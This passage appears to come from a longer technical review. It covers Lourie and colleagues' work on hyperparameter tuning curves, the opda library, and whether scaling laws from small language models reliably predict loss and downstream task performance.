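Lourie and colleagues call γ the *effective number of hyperparameters*. It is usually much smaller than the number tuned, because changing the hyperparameters in some directions hardly affects the loss. Both DeBERTa models had five tuned hyperparameters but an effective number of one. Three image models of different generations, AlexNet, ResNet18 and ConvNext Tiny, each had seven tuned hyperparameters but an effective number of two. The researchers suggest that γ depends more on the hyperparameters and their ranges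 than on the model's design. Two comparisons are limited evidence for this, and in a 2026 paper Lourie and colleagues found that γ falls as language models grow.

Real training is also noisy. Two runs with identical hyperparameters can have different losses because they start from different random values and see the data in a different order. Adding normally distributed noise to the formula above produces the *noisy quadratic distribution*, which has four parameters. When lower scores are better, they mean the following:

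- α is the average loss with the best possible hyperparameters.
- β is the upper end of the range before noise. For a given α and γ, a lower β means that good settings are more common.
- γ is the effective number of hyperparameters.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Because α is an average, a lucky run can score better than α. Once the excess loss is about as small as σ, further search increasingly selects lucky runs instead of better settings, and the halving rule stops working.

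Statisticians already had a general theory of extreme values that leads to a closely related distribution. Starting from the bowl has the advantage that each parameter describes something a researcher might want to know. For example, an estimate of α indicates how good a model would be with perfect tuning.

### Testing the theory

The theory only describes scores better than some threshold, so its usefulness depends on how much of the search space produces such scores. The team trained 1,024 randomly chosen configurations of each of three models.

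| Model | Task | Share of scores in the simple region |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with 33 million parameters | Predicting web text | 44% |
| DeBERTaV3 | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 57% |
| ResNet18 | Classifying photographs | 34% |

In all three cases, the fitted distribution stayed inside the 95% confidence bands for the observed scores. A third of the search space is enough for the theory to cover nearly all of each tuning curve, because the median best of two tries is already in the top 29%. The simple region was smaller for AlexNet (18%) and ConvNext Tiny (20%), where the theory applies from about the fourth try.

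Lourie and his coauthors admit that their assumption about noise seemed too convenient, so they tested it separately. They chose eight ResNet18 configurations, from poor to excellent, and retrained each 128 times. The scores closely followed a normal distribution for all but the worst configuration, and their standard deviation settled at about 0.12 percentage points of error well before the simple region began. This is good evidence for ResNet18, but they didn't repeat the experiment on a language model.

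The proof has a more awkward assumption, that the loss surface curves upwards in every direction from the optimum. The paper concedes that this is rarely true in practice, since every experiment had fewer effective hyperparameters than tuned ones. It proposes ignoring the flat directions and applying the proof to the rest. It also argues that many different conditions can produce the same distribution, so experiments have to show whether it appears. That seems fair given how well the distribution fits, although all the models tested were small.

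For a more realistic test, the team took 48 of the 1,024 tries for each model and tried to predict the rest of the tuning curve. At 80% confidence, the earlier bands stopped being informative after eight tries, while bands from the noisy quadratic remained informative past 48. The new bands contained the true curve wherever the old ones did. However, the test used only one sample of 48 per model, which is too few to measure how often the new bands miss the true curve.

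Their reliability also depends on the threshold, which the researcher sets by eye. The advice is to fit the distribution at several thresholds and choose the loosest one that still looks right. If the threshold is too loose, the fit includes scores that the theory doesn't describe, and the stated confidence becomes unreliable. With 48 tries of ResNet18, only about 16 scores would be in the simple region, so the researcher has few scores to judge the fit by. The earlier bands are wider but don't depend on this judgment.

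### The opda library

Both methods are available in opda, short for "optimal design analysis", a Python library that Lourie first released in November 2023. A user runs a random search, gives opda the scores, and gets back a tuning curve with confidence bands. In the library's introductory example, with 32 accuracy scores, the estimated median best score rises from 84.6% after one try to 90.3% after two and 92.2% after five.

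opda's *Examples* also explain how to compare models that cost different amounts to train, by multiplying the number of tries by the average cost of each. If the old model trains for one pass through the data and the new one for between one and five, each try of the new model counts as three. The bands don't include any uncertainty about that average, so it needs to be accurate.

The same approach can test whether a hyperparameter is worth tuning. For DeBERTaV3, Lourie and his co-authors compared tuning the number of passes over the training data with keeping the default of three. After adjusting for compute, they found weak evidence that keeping the default was better.

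The noisy quadratic has been in the opda library since March 2024, well before the paper about it. According to the documentation, opda restricts the effective number of hyperparameters to whole numbers up to ten. The documentation also gives the reason opda doesn't use maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution. With one effective hyperparameter and no noise, the likelihood can become infinite, which makes the estimates unreliable. The software instead uses maximum spacing, a related method that avoids this problem.

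There is little sign so far that anyone outside Lourie's group has used opda or published criticism of it. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, cite the 2024 conference version of the confidence-band paper and study a similar problem. They sample several answers from a language model, keep the one that an automatic checker scores highest, and plot accuracy against the number of answers. Like Lourie, they argue that someone who picks a point after looking at the whole curve needs a band that covers the whole curve, and they derive their own bands to do this.

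Their 95% bootstrap bands missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%, slightly above the intended 5%. The severe failures that Lourie and his co-authors found may therefore not extend to every curve of this general type.

Lourie still seems to be the main user of the noisy quadratic. In the 2026 paper, he and his co-authors treat a poor fit as a warning that the search probably missed the best settings.

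## What small models can reveal about large ones

Training a very large language model dozens of times just to tune it is too expensive, so researchers experiment on small models and hope the results carry over. Their main tool is the *scaling law*, a formula that predicts how loss or task performance changes with model size, data or computing power.

The best-established laws are for pretraining loss, a language model's loss at predicting ordinary text before any training for particular tasks. The standard formula is

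*L*(*p*, *d*) = ε + ζ / *p*^ι + η / *d*^κ

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and researchers fit the other five values to results. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. If ι is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the parameters halves the second term. The *irreducible error*, ε, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

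Developers care less about this loss than about *downstream tasks*, which test what a pretrained model can do, such as answering questions. In a 2025 paper, Lourie examined whether performance on these tasks scales predictably, and in a 2026 paper, he examined whether very small models are enough to find the law for pretraining loss.

### Predicting task performance

The 2025 paper reanalyses data from earlier studies, mainly one with a much more optimistic title. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted task performance in two steps, first the loss and then the error rate that goes with it:

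error = *a* − *k* · exp(−*cL*)

where *a*, *k* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within 0.05% of its true value, using a twentieth of the computing power it took to train the model. Individual tasks were much harder. The prediction for HellaSwag, one of the tasks in Rainbow, was off by 26% for the same model and by about 80% for models trained on two other collections of text. Gadre and colleagues reported this themselves and left individual tasks to future work.

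Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took up that question with all 46 tasks in the earlier study's results. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On these, the score was close to a straight line once they had transformed the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five irregular patterns:

- *Inverse*: performance gets worse as the loss improves.
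- *Nonmonotonic*: performance changes direction along the way.
- *Noisy*: there is a trend, but the scores scatter widely around it.
- *Trendless*: performance has no clear relationship to the loss.
- *Breakthrough*: performance barely moves and then rises quickly, so early results give little warning.

The 39% depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Gadre and colleagues picked their 17 because at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance on each, and the 46 include the tasks that failed this test. Some of the irregularity probably comes from tasks that were too hard for the models. But difficulty can't explain all of it, because CommonsenseQA, which Lourie co-wrote, was one of the 17 and still had a nonmonotonic curve. The paper also has no numerical cut-off for "predictable", so other researchers might sort the borderline cases differently.

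### Changing the validation text or the set-up

Researchers measure pretraining loss on validation text kept out of training. To compare models trained on different data, they need to use the same validation text for every model. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can reverse the result of the comparison.

They compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large text collections. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the validation text came from C4, but the C4 models did better when it was code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models followed the same curve with C4 as the validation text, but the C4 models looked far better when the validation text was code.

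The task scores are the same in both versions of each graph and only the losses change, so the reversal doesn't mean that either set of models got better at the task. A model trained on English web pages will be bad at predicting code, so whatever it scores in English will look impressive next to its high loss on code. A graph of score against loss is therefore a poor way to choose training data, unless there is a good reason to prefer one validation text.

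The last part of the paper compares ten tasks that appear in both that study and *DataDecide* (2025), in which Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 text collections. Lourie, Hu and Cho took 25 of these models, each saved at eight points in training, and measured the loss of all 200 saved versions on C4 so that they could plot both studies on the same axes. They highlight three tasks where the trends differed:

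- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first study but followed a clean law in DataDecide.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a trend in the first study but none in DataDecide.
- MMLU, a broad exam, improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

The BoolQ result is the least worrying, since the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend. For CommonsenseQA, the first study used fewer answer choices, and the studies also differed in prompts and model design. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it does show that a law found in one laboratory may not hold in another, even for the same benchmark. One of the ten tasks, SocialIQA, had wrong answer labels in the software used for the first study, so the authors left it out of their analysis.

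They acknowledge that the two studies might share biases they missed. They call only current practice "unreliable", and say better methods of measuring and fitting might solve the problem, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine.

### Replies and a follow-up

Neither of the teams whose data they reanalysed seems to have published a direct reply. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, since four of its eight authors, including Jesse Dodge, also worked on DataDecide. Dodge had introduced the first estimator of tuning curves. Heineman and colleagues found that tasks whose scores fluctuate more near the end of training tend to be harder to predict (a correlation of 0.65 across 30 tasks).

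One of their remedies is to measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers. This reduced the prediction error on 73% of the benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the error fell from 39% to 6%. These results support the hope that better measurement would help, though anyone who needs to predict the number of right answers still has to work it out from the probability.

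A team at Apple disputes the 2025 paper's conclusion more openly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, cite it as an example of the view that they challenge. They skip the loss and predict accuracy *Q* directly from computing power *C*:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

For tasks where guessing earns points, they first rescale *Q* so that guessing scores zero. They tested the formula on 12 popular benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For training runs up to 6.7 times larger than those used to fit it, its predictions were off by an average of two percentage points.

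This is good evidence that forecasting can work, but the conditions were favourable. In this test, Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed and fitted the formula only to scores at least five points above chance. Lourie and his co-authors had said that predictable laws "often exist" but that researchers must check for them each time. The Apple results fit that advice, although they make the title of Lourie's paper look too sweeping.

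Lourie and Cho also worked on a different solution, described in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a small neural network to continue each task's accuracy curve instead of seeking one formula for all tasks. Given the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though only the formula received the true future loss.

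The network takes the model's loss on each token as input. A version given only past accuracy did better on eight of ten main benchmarks than a version also given the average loss, so the average seems to have helped little. A big drawback for planning is that the method can predict the rest of a large run only after someone has started it.

### Scaling laws from 4 million parameters

By 2025, researchers had concluded that scaling laws for pretraining loss were unreliable when based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer. In the 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning. The formula describes the best loss possible at each size, and small models rarely reach it because few people tune them enough.

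The team trained language models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on educational web pages. They tuned seven hyperparameters by random search, trying more than 800 settings at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They fitted the law to results from the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, and tested it on the largest.

With 4 settings per size, no law was visible. With 16, the law was too noisy to estimate. With 64, it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. With the full search, the law's prediction of the 268-million-parameter model's loss was typically off by about 0.004 bits per character.

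Other choices mattered less, or in a different way. Researchers have disagreed about which parameters to count, but all six ways of counting produced a reasonable law. Gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared prediction error by 98%. The paper still treats this as a refinement, because a rough law was visible without it but not with too few settings.

The figure of 256 depends on how wide the search is. This one covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, a ten-thousandfold range. Someone who already knew roughly where the good values were would need fewer tries.

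Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Ten random tries would therefore find at least one such setting 56% of the time for the smaller model and 96% of the time for the larger one. Fitting a scaling law requires far more precision than 0.1 bits, which helps explain why tuning the small models took hundreds of tries.

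The effective number of hyperparameters also fell to one as the models grew. If the noise is negligible and the range of losses stays the same, a search that takes 100 tries with two effective hyperparameters takes about 14 with one and about 860 with three. This is convenient for anyone scaling up, because the small models that are hard to tune also take less computation to train. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor.

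### The limits of extrapolation

Even with good tuning, a law fitted to small models becomes unreliable for much larger ones. The team fitted the law several times to the four smallest sizes, using a separate sample of 128 runs per size each time. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales.

This happens because the terms for parameters and data shrink towards zero as models grow, leaving only the irreducible error. Small models are far from that limit, so they provide little information about it, and the estimates varied wildly between samples.

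A simplified case shows how errors carry over. Suppose the irreducible error is known and the rest of the law is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With four evenly spaced model sizes, the prediction for the next size up is

*y*₅ = −½*y*₁ + 0*y*₂ + ½*y*₃ + *y*₄

where *y*₁ to *y*₄ are the logarithms of the measured losses, from smallest model to largest. Any error in the largest model's loss goes straight into the prediction, while an error in the second model's has no effect. One size further up, the weight on the largest model rises to 1.3, so the prediction magnifies the error. The authors use this to work out how to divide a budget, with many cheap runs at the smallest size but most of the computing power at the largest. They haven't yet tested the plan.

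### Pre-norm and post-norm

To show what small models can do in practice, Lourie and colleagues returned to an old question about transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to its input. Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the stack to keep them in a workable range, and it can come after the addition (*post-norm*) or before the layer's main calculation (*pre-norm*):

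post-norm: *x* → Norm(*x* + *f*(*x*))

pre-norm: *x* → *x* + *f*(Norm(*x*))

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which made training delicate. Researchers tried pre-norm in 2018, but the field settled on it only in 2020, after a theoretical analysis of why it trains better.

The team trained both designs at three sizes, fitted the laws to the two smaller ones and checked them on the largest. If data grows in proportion to parameters, the compute needed for a run grows with the square of the model's size. One run with a billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

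| Parameters | Post-norm runs | Pre-norm runs | Combined cost, in billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 511 | 128 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 512 | 128 | 0.63 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 4.00 |

The main runs in the comparison took about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model, and the largest models account for 86% of that. The team also branched eight short runs off each main run to lower the learning rate at different points, which by the paper's description would roughly double the total.

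Post-norm was harder to tune throughout. The noisy quadratic distribution fitted a smaller share of its scores, and many settings clustered around a mediocre loss even at larger sizes. Pre-norm also scaled better across the sizes tested.

Beyond those sizes, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm if each design is assumed to have its own irreducible error. If the two are assumed to share one, pre-norm stays ahead. Both versions predicted the held-out size about equally well, so the data don't show which assumption is correct.

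The authors choose pre-norm because it did better where the law is most reliable and because a design that nobody can tune is worse in practice, whatever its potential. That is sensible, but they already knew the answer, and a researcher in 2018 with the same graphs could reasonably have worried about the fit in which post-norm wins. The experiment is stronger evidence that post-norm is hard to tune than it is that small models could have settled which design was better.

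### When lower loss means better performance

The case study compares the two designs by pretraining loss, despite the 2025 paper's finding that lower loss doesn't always bring better task results. The 2026 paper accepts that finding but relies on a narrower claim, that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they reach the same loss.

The two claims are compatible. Suppose that, for a given set of training data, each task has a curve linking loss to performance. The 2025 paper shows that the curve can bend, fall or change with the data. The 2026 method only needs both designs to follow the same curve, whatever its shape. The design with the better scaling law reaches every point on that curve with less compute. On a task where performance falls as loss decreases, though, the better design would score worse than the other at the same compute.

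The evidence for a shared curve is good but incomplete. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Changing the training data substantially shifted the relationship between pretraining loss and loss on test questions, while changing the design, size or training settings made little difference. But they measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy, and one model followed the pattern on a science test without ever beating chance. Lourie and colleagues did measure accuracy, and both designs followed the same trend on several multiple-choice tasks, but they tested only very small models.

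Later studies are divided. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of different sizes that used different methods to stretch limited data all fell on one curve. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that changing the design or the optimizer (the procedure that updates the model during training) shifted the loss on all tokens by roughly the same amount, while changing the data source could affect some tokens more than others.

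Loss can also fail to predict task results when the data is held fixed. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss by 2 to 7 percentage points on artificial data. The optimizer in *Nexus* (2026) improved task results while leaving the loss almost unchanged. *SMELT* (2026) tests a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. Its gains on tasks were larger than its loss would predict, and the difference grew with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studied similar designs and found that much of the improvement on tasks followed the loss, but some depended on the design.

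The choice of validation text can matter too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) ranked models by their loss on text held out from the training data, as the 2026 paper does. Agreement with the ranking by benchmark scores was only 42%. It rose to between 87% and 94% on validation texts chosen for their relevance to the benchmarks, but some of that improvement is built in, because the developers picked the code samples for their agreement with programming benchmarks.

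So the 2026 paper's claim that loss "fully captures" capability for fixed data is too strong. Loss is a useful approximation of capability for comparing ordinary designs, and it is least reliable when the difference in loss is small or one design is unusual. The authors recommend checking it on a few tasks each time, which takes little compute, but a check on small models could miss a difference that grows with scale, as in SMELT.

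The method also can't help someone choose training data, the problem Aioli was meant to solve. Changing the data changes the curve, so a lower loss may not mean better performance. Predicting task scores directly is also risky, as the 2025 paper shows.
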